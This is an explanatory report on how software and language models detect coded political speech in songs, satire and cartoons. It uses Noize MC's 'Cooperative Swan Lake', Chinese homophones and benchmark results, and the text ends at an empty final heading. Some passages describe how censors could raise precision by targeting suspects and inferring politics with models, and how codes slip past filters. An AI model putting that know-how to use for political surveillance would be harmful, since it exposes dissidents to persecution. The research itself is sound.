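# Automated moderation of coded political speech in lyrics, satire and art

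## What is coded political speech, and how does automated moderation work?

Coded political speech is expression whose political meaning depends on knowledge shared by the speaker and the intended audience. People use it mostly where open criticism of a government is dangerous. It can be a nickname for a dictator, a poem about a sixteenth-century massacre or a song about a ballet. Russians call the literary kind "Aesopian language", a term that the nineteenth-century satirist Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin took from the Greek fabulist Aesop and used for his own way of getting past the tsar's censors.

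Automated moderation is the use of software to find, label, restrict or remove content, with or without human review. Social networks, video sites and music services depend on it because they receive far more material than their staff could review. Much of the software looks for content such as pornography, threats and copied recordings. A veiled insult to a president is harder to detect because its individual words are usually harmless.

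### The main forms

Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, sort coded expressions by how a reader gets from the surface form to the hidden meaning, regardless of the speaker's motive. They list eleven ways, and a single expression can use several. Political speech relies mainly on four broader forms.

The simplest form of coded political speech is substitution, in which the speaker swaps a risky word for a misspelling, a similar-sounding word, an emoji or an agreed alias. In his time, Soviet citizens called Stalin "the boss", "mustache" or "bootblack", according to the Soviet-era writer Lev Loseff, whose *On the Beneficence of Censorship* (1984) is a study of how Russian authors hid political meanings in print.

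Metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, and allegory extends this through a whole work. Loseff's main example is Bella Akhmadulina's poem "Saint Bartholomew's Night". On the surface it is about the massacre of French Protestants in 1572, but Soviet readers took it as a lament for a generation raised amid Stalin's terror. Everything in the poem could have happened in France, with no anachronisms such as labour camps. Loseff thinks this plausibility separates Aesopian writing from the ordinary fable, whose readers don't expect the surface story to be believable.

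Irony and satire are often coded, but they don't have to be. A cartoon that names a president and calls him a thief is satire, but it isn't coded. Loseff makes the same point about the Roman poet Juvenal, and adds that Aesopian writing can also be tragic or sentimental.

Another form is conspicuous silence, in which the speaker conveys a message by leaving something out. Mikhail Shatrov's play *The Bolsheviks* shows the party leadership on 30 August 1918, earnestly debating whether to adopt terror as a temporary measure. The audience knows, but the characters do not, that the terror will last for decades and destroy some of them.

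### Clear to the audience, deniable to the official

A speaker using code has to make the second meaning clear to the audience without letting officials prove it, which would be dangerous. Loseff calls the devices that conceal the second meaning "screens" and those that draw attention to it "markers". A marker can be slight. When the singer Kobzon, a Jew who did not want to emigrate, performed a hackneyed old song with the line "But me, I don't want to leave", the opening chords were enough to alert the audience, because nobody sang that song any more and he must have had a reason to choose it.

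Loseff uses information theory to explain why a censor would let a marker through. Any text contains permitted material, perhaps some forbidden material, and noise, meaning padding, odd word choices and bad writing. The censor deletes only the forbidden material, because bad writing is a problem for critics. The author's only chance is therefore to make forbidden material look like noise, so that the censor takes it for clumsy writing but informed readers recognize it as a signal.

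Philosophers have studied how speakers can plausibly deny what they meant. In *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, Peet (2024) imagines a speeding driver who tells a police officer that he has plenty of cash and asks whether they could settle the matter on the spot. In an earlier experiment with a similar dialogue, most people put the chance that this was a bribe at 99%. Peet argues that the officer has good reason to be almost certain but does not *know*, because a few drivers really are naive enough to think they can pay a fine at the roadside, and she cannot rule out that this is one of them. Without knowledge, he argues, she cannot properly hold the driver responsible. *Why bother with plausible deniability?* (MIT News, 2026) describes the work of Sam Berstler, who thinks a denial can succeed even when nobody believes it, because social norms let people fight unofficially while staying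 polite officially.

Both accounts depend on the large assumption that a censor feels bound by something, whether a standard of proof or a norm of politeness.

### "Cooperative Swan Lake"

The Russian rapper Noize MC (Ivan Alekseyev) released "Cooperative Swan Lake" in April 2023. He lives in exile, and Russia has designated him a "foreign agent", a legal status that makes it nearly impossible to work there. The song's tune is Tchaikovsky's Dance of the Little Swans, according to the notes in masterandmargarita.eu's *Кооператив «Лебединое озеро»*.

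To Russians who remember the Soviet Union, *Swan Lake* on television means that something has happened to the country's leaders. Mediazona's *Uncooperative* (2025) explains that state television would broadcast the ballet to signal a leader's death. The national channels also showed it in place of the news during the attempted coup of August 1991, and the Soviet Union was gone by the end of that year. When Noize MC sings "let the swans dance", he is asking for the end of Putin's rule, and quite possibly for Putin's death.

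The title's second target is *Ozero* ("lake" in Russian), a cooperative of country houses that Putin and seven associates founded near St Petersburg in 1996. In Loseff's terms, "Swan Lake" is the screen and "Cooperative" is the marker, because the word is out of place next to the name of a ballet.

Parts of the lyric are much blunter. An "old man" trembles for his "Lake", and the singer wants Vladimir Solovyov, a state television host, off the screen (the name puns on the Russian for nightingale). Another line asks, with an obscenity, where "you" have been for eight years. Noize MC is turning a question back on supporters of the invasion of Ukraine, who often used it to accuse critics of having ignored the fighting in the Donbas since 2014.

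A St Petersburg court banned the song in May 2025, but reports differ on what the ban covered. According to The Moscow Times' *Singing These Songs in Russia Could Land You in Jail* (2025), the court outlawed the song as "extremist". According to Re: Russia's *Dangerous Notes*, which draws on a lawyer from the rights group OVD-Info, the court declared it "prohibited information" for forming a negative attitude to the authorities, the president and his supporters, and barred its distribution on YouTube and Noize MC's own website. On this narrower account, the ruling did not cover live performance. This matters because performing "extremist" material is a crime in Russia. The narrower account looks more likely. When police arrested street musicians who had the song in their repertoire that October, they charged them over an unauthorised gathering, and charged the singer with "discrediting" the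 army through two other songs.

Mediazona quotes the court's complaint about insults that "can be identified with a figure symbolising the people of the Russian Federation". The court had to describe the hidden reference in order to ban it, though it still avoided Putin's name in that phrase. The police officer in Peet's example needs to know what the driver meant, but this court only needed the insults to be ones that "can be identified" with Putin. Deniability gives a speaker very little protection under that standard.

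### The song in the moderation pipeline

Suppose a fan uploads the song to a service that uses all the common methods, starting with the cheapest.

*Hash matching* finds copies of a known image, video or recording by comparing digital fingerprints. For music, the usual software picks out peaks of energy at particular times and frequencies, turns pairs of peaks into short codes and looks these up in a database, so it can only identify recordings that someone has already added. It is very good at recognising copies of those recordings but poor at recognising new performances of the same songs. Haseeb, Hammoudeh and Xia (2026), in *Turning music identification into a neural forward pass*, tested an open-source program of this type, Dejavu, on five-second clips from a set of 1,000 tracks. It identified 99.3% of clean clips, 56.9% of clips with background noise and 15.7% of clips from live versions.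 A service that has fingerprinted the studio recording of "Cooperative Swan Lake" would catch re-uploads but probably miss a phone video of a crowd singing it.

Other software can recognise a crowd's version of the song. In *Unified Music Identification for Tracks and Versions*, Araz, Serrà and colleagues (2026) found that models built to match exact recordings had essentially no ability to recognise covers and live takes, while models trained on different versions of the same piece recognised them well enough to be useful. In *Automatic Live Music Song Identification Using Multi-level Deep Sequence Similarity Learning* (2025), a model trained on cover songs matched 87.1% of live recordings to the right studio version. So a cover is most likely to escape detection if the platform doesn't use the second kind of model. Neither kind detects meaning, and because of this song's tune, a version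 matcher might just as easily link it to the ballet.

A *keyword list* checks titles, descriptions and transcribed lyrics against forbidden strings, but there are few useful strings to match here. "Swan Lake" would also match recordings of Tchaikovsky's ballet, and "Ozero" is an everyday noun. The line about eight years would catch the war's supporters along with its opponents. The full title would work for a while, until fans shorten or misspell it. Firoozfar and colleagues note that users replace codewords once these become recognisable, and detectors built on fixed lists fall behind.

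A *classifier* is a model that assigns content to a category, usually with a score for how likely the category is. Engineers train it on examples that people have labelled. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy"; it infers the rule from what the labelled examples have in common. Swearing is easy to learn this way. Yandex Music, a big Russian streaming service, lets its algorithm put an age label on a track without human help when it confidently detects explicit language. Mockery of a president through a reference to ballet is harder to learn unless the training examples include something similar. A classifier might well flag "Cooperative Swan Lake" for its obscenities and pass a gentle ballad with the same message.

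A *large language model* (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text, can apply a written rule directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a policy and the content to judge, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. The training data for a model of this kind probably included plenty of writing about August 1991, so the model can in principle connect the swans with the fall of a government. How it then judges the song depends on the rule. The song would break a ban on negative attitudes to the president, but arguably not a ban on calls to violence. The rule's level of detail also matters. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), models flagged roughly half as many posts and came closer to human judgments when detailed enforcement rules were added to the bare category names.

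An LLM can also judge only the material the platform gives it. St Petersburg police objected to another Noize MC song, "Svetlaya Polosa", whose lyrics never mention the war, and they cited his social media post about a listener who had played it during a drone attack on Kyiv. A model given only the lyrics would have had no evidence of that connection. Cost also limits how much content an LLM can review. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its slower reasoning model should examine. In such a system, a veiled song that the classifiers miss never reaches the model that might have understood it. People also keep inventing new codes. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that AI "can only look backward", so moderation still needs deliberation, appeals and people who can interpret a community's values.

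*Human review* is the last and most expensive step. At Yandex Music, the algorithm reports a possible problem, moderators decide what to do, outside linguists may advise on difficult tracks, and whoever uploaded the content can appeal. Reviewers can only recognise references they know. A Russian moderator old enough to remember 1991 would understand the *Swan Lake* reference without help, but the Soviet critic Arkady Belinkov insulted the regime's favourite novelist, Mikhail Sholokhov, in words so obscure that the censors evidently missed the reference, and Belinkov's book went through two editions. Experts can also supply the grounds for a ban. According to Charter 97's *Russia Banned The Songs Of The Group "Leningrad"* (2025), another St Petersburg court banned five of the band's songs after staff of a teacher-training academy found "signs of incitement to violent actions" in the lyrics.

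### Counting the errors

Take a catalogue of 1,000 songs, 50 of them coded. The software flags 80 songs, and 40 of those are coded.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not coded | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The 40 ordinary songs that the software flagged are *false positives*, and the 10 coded songs that it missed are *false negatives*. *Precision* is the share of flagged songs that are coded, here 40 out of 80, or 50%. *Recall* is the share of coded songs that the system flags, 40 out of 50, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of ordinary songs that the system flags by mistake, 40 out of 950, or 4.2%. A company could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 4.2% even though half of its flags are wrong, and this mismatch grows as coded songs become rarer in the catalogue.

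Most systems have a *threshold*, the score above which they flag or remove content. Raising it usually improves precision but can lower recall. Real systems can differ widely on both measures. In a random sample of 1,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, annotators working with Majumdar and colleagues judged 27 to be harmful. Bluesky's own moderation had a precision of 100% and a recall of 12%, which means it caught about three of the 27 posts and flagged no harmless ones. The best model, Gemini 3.5, had a precision of 55% and a recall of 67%, so it caught about 18 harmful posts and flagged about 15 harmless ones. Bluesky's categories are things like pornography, threats and rudeness, so neither result is much evidence of how well a system would handle satire, though moderating satire involves the same trade-off between missing harmful posts and flagging harmless ones.

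### Detection, decision, order

News reports often fail to distinguish between detection by software, a decision by a platform and an order from a government. When software flags a song, it produces a match or a score, and the song stays up until a person or an automatic rule set by the platform acts on that result. The platform decides whether to remove the song, rank it lower in search results, label it or do nothing. An order comes from a court or government agency and may concern a song that no software flagged.

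Yandex Music describes its own checks separately from removals that authorities or courts request. Meduza's *Russian authorities ordered removal of 4,333 pieces of content from Yandex* (2023) reported that Yandex Music deleted 4,333 items in the first nine months of 2023, all in response to government demands. The figure therefore reflects how much content Roskomnadzor, the federal censorship agency, wanted removed, and is no evidence of how well Yandex's algorithms detect dissent.

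The EU's Digital Services Act pushes companies to keep the categories apart. They must disclose how far they rely on automated tools and human oversight, and Yandex's report on its search engine counts orders from EU governments separately (it received none in the year to February 2025). Outsiders mostly have to guess how a particular post was moderated. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) treats labels that arrive in large numbers within seconds as probably automated, and labels that take hours or days as probably involving people. This method is sensible, but it could not identify a machine's flag that sat in a queue until a moderator confirmed it.

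The May 2025 ruling on "Cooperative Swan Lake" was a government order. YouTube decides whether to block the video everywhere, only in Russia (geoblocking), or not at all. It is not known how the authorities first learned of the song, or whether software was involved.

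## How well do language models recognise coded wording?

A language model is more likely than a keyword list to recognise coded wording, because its training text includes people using codes, explaining them and joking about them. In a 2026 test on 2,000 English posts, good models distinguished coded posts from ordinary ones with about 80% accuracy, but the way the researchers picked the posts makes this result less impressive.

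### Eleven ways to hide a meaning

Firoozfar and colleagues based the first version of their eleven classes, or mechanisms, on linguistic theory and older schemes, including a 2014 study of Chinese "morphs" (disguised names for people and things). They then revised the list until a fresh sample of 300 posts needed no new class. Six of the eleven matter most in politics.

Sound substitution replaces a word with something that sounds like it. Chinese is well suited to this because so many words differ only in tone. The "grass mud horse" (*cǎonímǎ*), an imaginary alpaca that became a mascot of opposition to internet censorship around 2009, sounds almost the same as an obscenity about the listener's mother. "River crab" (*héxiè*) sounds like "harmony" (*héxié*), the Communist Party's word for the orderly society it said it was building, and users joked that censors had "river-crabbed" their posts.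 A model that knows how the characters sound can get from "river crab" to "harmony", but to understand the joke it must also know that "harmonise" had become slang for "censor".

Chinese internet users use the alias Winnie-the-Pooh for Xi Jinping, after pictures that set the president beside the bear. A model that has no information about the comparison can't tell from the words who is meant. Other aliases contain a clue, such as "putler", which most readers will recognise as Putin plus Hitler. It appears in *SLURG* (2025), a study of online talk about the war in Ukraine. "Putler" also fits the taxonomy's class for newly built words.

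Circumlocution describes a thing without naming it. For example, "May 35th" means 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Readers can work out the date by counting four days past the end of May, but a model also has to connect it with the reason someone would avoid writing it. The phrase could also count as a cipher because it requires a calculation.

Metaphor belongs to the same class as metonymy, in which a thing stands for something associated with it. Noize MC's use of *Swan Lake* is metonymy. A model needs to know the history of Soviet television to decode it, and a description of the ballet's plot would not help.

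Codes can also cross between languages. The Chinese character 润 means "moist" or "profit", but its romanised spelling is "run", so during the lockdowns of 2022 people used it to talk about fleeing the country. When Chinese censors blocked #MeToo, feminists posted emoji of a bowl of rice and a rabbit, because "rice rabbit" in Mandarin is *mǐ tù*, which sounds like "me too". To recognise this code, a model has to link the emoji to their Mandarin names, and those names to the English phrase they sound like.

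The other five classes are altered spellings, abbreviations, ciphers, ordinary words with an agreed second meaning, and newly built words. "RuZZian" is an altered spelling that mocks the letter Z, which Russian forces painted on their vehicles. "1312" is a cipher for ACAB, "all cops are bastards", in which each digit gives a letter's place in the alphabet. Of the 1,737 coded expressions in the study, 257 used more than one mechanism. For example, "161" is a cipher for AFA, which is an abbreviation of Anti-Fascist Action.

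### The test on 2,000 posts

Firoozfar and colleagues collected 1,400 English TikTok captions from spring 2026 and 600 Bluesky posts from the preceding autumn and winter. They chose some at random and others for containing words that often appear in codes. Two trained annotators read every post, decided whether it contained a code, marked the exact words and then assigned a mechanism. They agreed well on whether a post contained a code (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and settled disagreements by discussion. They found codes in 44.8% of the posts.

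The researchers then tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 on the posts, using six prompts. One prompt had no taxonomy, four had older taxonomies and one had the new taxonomy. All six included the same four worked examples.

GPT-5.4 sorted 78.5% of posts correctly without a taxonomy and 84.3% with the new taxonomy. The other two models improved less, Sonnet from 82.2% to 83.2% and DeepSeek from 79.8% to 82.8%. Older methods trained on labelled posts scored about 68%, and a program that always answered "not coded" would have scored 55.2%.

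The published rates imply that GPT-5.4 found about 692 of the 896 coded posts, up from 540, and raised about 110 false alarms, up from 74. Much of the improvement came from Bluesky, where accuracy rose from 75.3% to 88.0%, while on TikTok it rose only from 79.9% to 82.7%, so a platform can't assume it would gain six points of accuracy.

Models seem to have learned more about codes than they use unprompted. A list of tricks helps a model even though its training data must have described them all. Similarly, *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, cites a 2023 finding by Mendelsohn and colleagues that models explained dogwhistles better when the prompt defined the term. A dogwhistle is a phrase that sounds innocent to most people but carries a message for a particular group.

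GPT-5.4 was slightly less accurate with two of the older taxonomies than with no taxonomy. The prompt may explain this, because it limited the task to codes that fit the listed categories. A model that follows this instruction will ignore coded wording outside those categories, even if it recognises it.

The table below gives the share of posts with each kind of code that GPT-5.4 flagged.

| Mechanism | Example from the study | Posts | No taxonomy | New taxonomy |
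|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | "w33d" for weed | 151 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Sound substitution | "not see" for Nazi | 331 | 64.7% | 76.4% |
| Abbreviation | "DV" for domestic violence | 240 | 59.2% | 72.1% |
| Cipher | "1312" for ACAB | 63 | 58.7% | 95.2% |
| Agreed second meaning | "accountant" for sex worker | 128 | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| Newly built word | "covidiot" | 56 | 51.8% | 82.1% |
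| Alias | "the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos | 29 | 62.1% | 100% |
| Circumlocution | "passed away" for died | 135 | 65.2% | 76.3% |
| Metaphor and metonymy | "snow" for cocaine | 45 | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Emoji and symbols | a juice carton for "Jews" | 72 | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| Translation or change of script | "muerte" for death | 10 | 40.0% | 80.0% |

Sound substitution and circumlocution, which are among the most useful techniques for dissidents, remained among the hardest for models to recognise even with help. The perfect score for aliases is based on only 29 posts, and an alias such as "the bald billionaire" is easy to decode. The comparison also favours the new taxonomy, because its own classes define the rows.

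Few of the study's examples are political. Its prompt told models to count an expression only if its hidden meaning was sensitive or likely to attract moderation, and listed sex, violence, drugs, self-harm, abuse and damage to reputations. Political expressions could count only under a catch-all for material that platforms restrict, whereas a government using the same model would presumably list politics first.

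### Finding the exact phrase

A model's yes-or-no verdict on a post can be marked correct even if the model spots only one of three codes in a caption, or mistakes an innocent word for a code. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore also asked each model to copy out the coded words, and compared its answers with the words the annotators had marked. They accepted a rough overlap as a match.

Without a taxonomy, GPT-5.4 found 48.3% of the coded phrases, and 79.1% of the phrases it picked out were correct. With the taxonomy, it found 62.3%, but only 70.7% of its picks were correct, probably because a longer list of tricks gives the model more ways to mistake an innocent phrase for a coded one. Sonnet also found more coded phrases with lower precision, while DeepSeek improved on both measures.

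Ciphers show most clearly that a model can flag a post correctly without recognising the coded wording in it. With the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 flagged 95.2% of the posts that contained a cipher but found only 44.9% of the ciphers.

When a model picks out the wrong phrase, the harm depends on how its output is used. If a flag sends the post to a human reviewer, the mistake wastes a minute of the reviewer's time. If a censor adds the phrase to a blocklist, ordinary posts containing it will be taken down for as long as it stays on the list. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend their method only for a first screening, and warn that identifying the mechanism used to hide a meaning doesn't explain why somebody hid it.

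### Bad restaurants, in code

Chinese diners abroad sometimes hide a complaint inside a polite review, where the owner and translation software won't detect it. One such review includes the English words "newspaper eat". In Mandarin that is *bào chī*, which is what *bù hǎo chī* ("not tasty") sounds like when spoken quickly. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, gathered 7,744 Chinese reviews of American businesses from Google Maps, 900 of them coded, and tested whether five models could tell the coded reviews from the rest. The prompt defined coded language and gave examples.

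| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 80% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 67% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 68% |

Gemini missed only 8% of the coded reviews, though a third of its flags were wrong. The two weakest models, Qwen and Llama, are small ones that anyone can run on modest hardware. Qwen missed most of the coded reviews, while Llama flagged too many reviews that weren't coded.

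Wan and colleagues also asked the models to name the type of code. DeepSeek correctly labelled 57% of the homophones that make no sense when read literally, and 46% of those that form a real phrase, such as "river crab", which give the reader less reason to sound them out.

These codes are also milder than the word "code" suggests. The most common one, with 102 appearances, replaces the Chinese particle meaning "of" with a character meaning "drip" because it sounds cute, and it hides nothing. Of the 184 distinct codes, 111 appeared only once. The researchers searched with a growing dictionary of known codes, so the collection lacks any code that neither the dictionary nor the search turned up, and models aren't penalised for missing those. Their real recall on inventive codes is probably lower than the measured figure.

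The bigger problem is that coded reviews are rare. Before searching specifically for them, Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews in full and found 19 coded ones, or 0.35%. In the finished collection, the share is 11.6%. If DeepSeek's scores hold for the whole collection, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the uncoded reviews. At the same rates, it would find 15 of the 19 coded reviews in the original batch but also flag about 166 uncoded ones, so its precision would drop from 77% to about 8%. This estimate is somewhat too low, because some of the uncoded reviews in the collection were included because they looked suspicious, and DeepSeek would wrongly flag a smaller share of an ordinary batch. But even with a third as many false alarms, most of its flags would be wrong. The problem is worse for the English posts, nearly half of which were coded.

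A censor can get round this by searching only in the days before a sensitive anniversary or only among people already under suspicion. Models can help to draw up the list of suspects. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that two models could reliably infer people's politics from discussions that weren't openly political, using cues such as Taylor Swift and Tesla. Codes should be more common among people who have something to hide, so narrowing the search to them would improve precision even if the model were no better at decoding.

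Firoozfar and colleagues ran their own prompts on 800 of the same Chinese reviews, about half of them coded, and got much worse results. GPT-5.4 found 17% of the coded reviews without the taxonomy and 42% with it. DeepSeek V4 went from 12% to 26%, and Sonnet from 54% to 79%. GPT-5-mini found 80% in the earlier test, and the prompt's rule about sensitive meanings is a likelier explanation for the gap than GPT-5.4 being much worse at Chinese puns. A disguised "delicious" isn't sensitive, so a model that decoded it perfectly might still have followed the prompt and answered no. The four worked examples were also all in English. Recall figures for coded speech should therefore be quoted with a description of what the model was prompted to look for.

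### New codes

Older Chinese filters converted a comment into pinyin, the standard romanised spelling, and compared the result with a list of banned words, according to *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026). Without tone marks, "grass mud horse" and the obscenity are both *caonima*, so such a filter easily catches the phrase. It would also flag a recipe for river crab if "harmony", which has the same pinyin without tone marks, were on the list. To reduce such errors, *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) added a second step. Its method looks up possible hidden words in a table of homophones, then uses a language model to filter them based on the rest of the sentence.

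Both methods need the target word to be on a list. People who invent codes hope that a new one will go undetected for a while because no list or training set contains it yet. That hope seems less justified for large language models than it did a year or two ago. As recently as July 2025, *Lost in Pronunciation* cited research in which such models struggled with insults disguised by homophones or emoji.

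The best evidence on new codes comes from the *xiehouyu*, a Chinese word game in which the speaker gives the first half of a saying and the listener supplies the second. "Confucius moves house" leads to "nothing but books", which really means "nothing but losing", because "book" and "lose" are both pronounced *shū*. In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2026) had linguistics students write new riddles of this kind and kept 243 good ones, which no model could have memorised. They then compared models' scores on these riddles with their scores on rare ones from a dictionary. Every riddle came with four possible answers.

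Native speakers got 71.5% of the rare riddles right and 68.6% of the new ones. Six leading Chinese models averaged 90.6% on the rare riddles but 67.0% on the new ones, which suggests that they had memorised much of the dictionary. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 95.8% to 64.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.4% on the rare riddles and 92.6% on the new ones, where it beat the native speakers by 24 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.9% on the new riddles.

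Novelty alone therefore no longer prevents the best models from recognising a pun. But the test was much easier than moderation. It presented each item as a riddle, and the three wrong answers came at random from other riddles, so a vague sense of the topic might often have been enough to pick the right one. A moderator has to notice that "Confucius moves house" has a hidden meaning when it appears among posts about people who are actually moving house.

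Hu and colleagues also asked three older Chinese models to explain riddles in their own words, without answer options, and had native speakers judge the explanations. On the new riddles, DeepSeek-R1 identified the pun 85% of the time and the other two models 67.5%. When a model couldn't find the pun, it sometimes made one up, typically by claiming that two words sound alike in some dialect. In a censor's system, the same error would produce a false accusation with a plausible explanation.

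OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since these tests. These models would probably score higher on the same material, at least on puns and ciphers, which a model can work out by reasoning. Better reasoning helps less with an alias that a group of friends agreed on last week.

### Political tests

Tests built around explicitly political speech are scarce. The closest is *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a filter for Chinese chatbots. The filter's 31 categories follow Chinese regulations and include inciting subversion of state power, damaging "the national image" and inciting separatism. To train the filter on veiled requests, the team used a language model to rewrite real users' prompts with homophones, cultural allusions, irony and nested meanings.

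The results are F1 scores out of 100, which are high only when precision and recall are both high. The largest version scored 90.0 for subversion, 88.9 for national security and image, and 88.6 for separatism. The best competing model, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard on a strict setting, scored between 76 and 79. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored between 20 and 30, but this is probably weak evidence of how well it reads Chinese innuendo, because Meta had no reason to train it to protect China's national image.

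Machine rewrites made up 62% of the test prompts and used the same techniques as the rewrites in the training set, so scores near 90 are less alarming for dissidents than they would be if they came from real posts. When the team left the rewrites out of training, the score for the broad category that includes these offences fell from 90.7 to 84.7. Part of that gain may come from the filter learning how one program disguises text. Four Chinese language models voted on the correct labels, and a fifth broke ties, so the score measures how well the filter agrees with other models. Yu and colleagues don't give a separate score for the disguised prompts. On ChineseSafe, a test set from another team, the filter scored 77.4.

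Allegory is harder to test because it may contain no odd word to find. *Animal Farm* criticises Stalin's Soviet Union without naming Stalin or the country. In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) asked models to interpret allegories of historical events. Gemini-2.5-Pro identified the intended event in 26% of cases, and in 73% when it was given the right background, such as who wrote the story and what sort of person was reading it.

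That difference is very large, and it favours whoever knows the most about the author. A platform that gives a model one anonymous poem should expect roughly the lower figure. A security service that already knows the poet's name, friends and previous arrests is much better placed, though it has little need for a language model to suspect the poet.

The same researchers tested whether models notice shared knowledge at all. In a card game, players had to give clues that some of the others would understand and the rest would not. Two of the players had read the same set of stories. When the researchers told Gemini-2.5-Pro about this, its reasoning took the shared stories into account 96% of the time. When it had to infer the fact from earlier rounds, the figure was 5%. A moderator faced with coded speech is usually in the second situation, since strangers on the internet don't announce which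 references they have in common. (The game tested players who were making up clues, so it is only indirect evidence about a model reading other people's.)

### Languages with little training data

Nearly all these results are for English and Mandarin, two of the languages with the most text online. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence for other languages and finds that multilingual models are trained on far more English than any other language and work substantially better in it. In AfriHate, one of the studies it covers, native speakers labelled hate speech and abuse in fifteen African languages, and the models' performance varied greatly between languages. A model that struggles to recognise open abuse in a language is unlikely to recognise coded wording in it, such as a pun on a minister's name.

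Weak moderation can still restrict speech. AfriHate cites documented cases in the Global South where platforms left abuse up, and others where keyword matching removed posts because nobody had checked the context. In a language that platforms neglect, moderation may miss an elaborate metaphor but remove a harmless sentence because it contains a flagged word.

Mixing languages also makes coded wording harder to recognise. Many multilingual speakers switch language in mid-sentence, or write one language in the script of another, without meaning to hide anything, but the same habit can disguise a message well. In the English test by Firoozfar and colleagues, 13 phrases relied on translation or a change of script. GPT-5.4 picked out one of them without the taxonomy and four with it. That sample is too small for a precise measurement, but larger tests are hard to find because, according to *Harm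 Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, most safety evaluations contain no mixed-language text.

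## Can machines understand satire, cartoons and song lyrics?

A model that decodes every pun in a post can still misunderstand satire, because satirists often repeat the view they are attacking in plain words. Noize MC's line about the eight years is one example. A model has to work out who is speaking and whether that person means what they say.

Cartoons and songs create other problems. A cartoon's picture and caption may each be harmless, and the criticism appears only when a reader puts them together. A song has a narrator, who may be a murderer or a loyal official even though the singer is neither. It follows the conventions of its genre, such as boasting in rap. The singer's delivery can turn a patriotic line into mockery, and the occasion can give an old song a new meaning, as when Kobzon sang about not wanting to leave.

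Early attempts to moderate with language models failed at a simpler task than interpreting satire, which was distinguishing between quoting a word and using it. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) describes informal tests that began in September 2023. When Boicel typed in a quotation containing a racial slur from a Malcolm X speech, GPT-4 returned a content warning and gave no information about the speaker or the history. When Boicel uploaded a screenshot of the same quotation, the model explained it. The warning probably came from a separate filter on typed text, so the test is weak evidence about the model's understanding, but a user would have received the warning whatever its source.

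### A weasel asks for votes

The *New Yorker* runs a contest in which readers write captions for a cartoonist's drawing. In one drawing, a man in a suit with an American flag on his lapel speaks at a podium in a forest clearing while animals watch. The caption is "As a weasel, I need your vote." *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025), a test of whether models can explain cartoons, lists two elements of the joke: people insult politicians by calling them weasels, and a weasel is also an animal.

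To understand a cartoon, a model has to read the text, identify the people, recognise the allusion, and then infer the target and the artist's stance.

Without the text, a model could easily mistake this picture of a politician campaigning among animals for a cartoon about conservation. Irony seems to depend heavily on the words. In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) erased the writing from political memes and asked models whether the memes were ironic. The F1 score of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, fell from 65 to 23 without the writing, but only to 62 when it had the writing without the picture.

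The man at the podium is a generic American politician, identifiable as one by his flag pin and aides. If a model matched his face to a real senator, it would misread a joke about politicians as an insult to one person. Insulting a head of state is a crime in some countries. Many political cartoons do show real people, and a model may fail to recognise them. *Late Fusion with Triplet Margin Objective for Multimodal Ideology Prediction and Analysis* (2022) reports that DeepFace, a face recognition program, often missed politicians in news images when their faces were small, blurred or in profile. Caricatures should be even harder to recognise because the artist distorts the face on purpose.

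A model that doesn't know the insult understands only half of the joke about a candidate who claims to be an animal to win the animal vote. That mistake is fairly harmless, but missing a symbol can reverse the meaning of a picture. *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a model's reading of Delacroix's painting of Medea, who murders her children in Greek myth. The model overlooked the dagger in her hand and concluded that the picture symbolised "balance and tenderness".

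Some visual allusions work only in one language. In traditional Chinese rebus art, a bat stands for good fortune because both words are pronounced *fú*. A Chinese cartoonist could use the same method to hide a criticism. *Creating a Lens of Chinese Culture* tested whether models could identify the objects in such pictures, match them to their symbolic meanings and explain the message. The models struggled with all three tasks.

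The weasel joke mocks politicians. But the voters in the drawing are a frog and a snake, so a model could also interpret it as mocking voters. That mistake would let the cartoon through a system that blocks ridicule of officials.

The remaining task is to identify the artist's stance. The politician speaks the caption, but the cartoon's creators think politicians are weasels. A model that attributed the caption to the artist would interpret it as a sincere request for votes and might label the cartoon as campaign material.

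A model that got each of the five steps right 90% of the time would fully understand only 59% of cartoons if its mistakes were unrelated. In practice the mistakes are related, because a model that recognises the president can often guess the target.

The weasel cartoon is also an easy case because it requires no knowledge of the news. A model trained before a scandal may not understand a joke about it. In *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, a survey of research on visual humour, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest letting models look up recent events and the customs of the community that shares the joke, but warn that irrelevant search results can mislead a model.

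### Spotting a joke and explaining it

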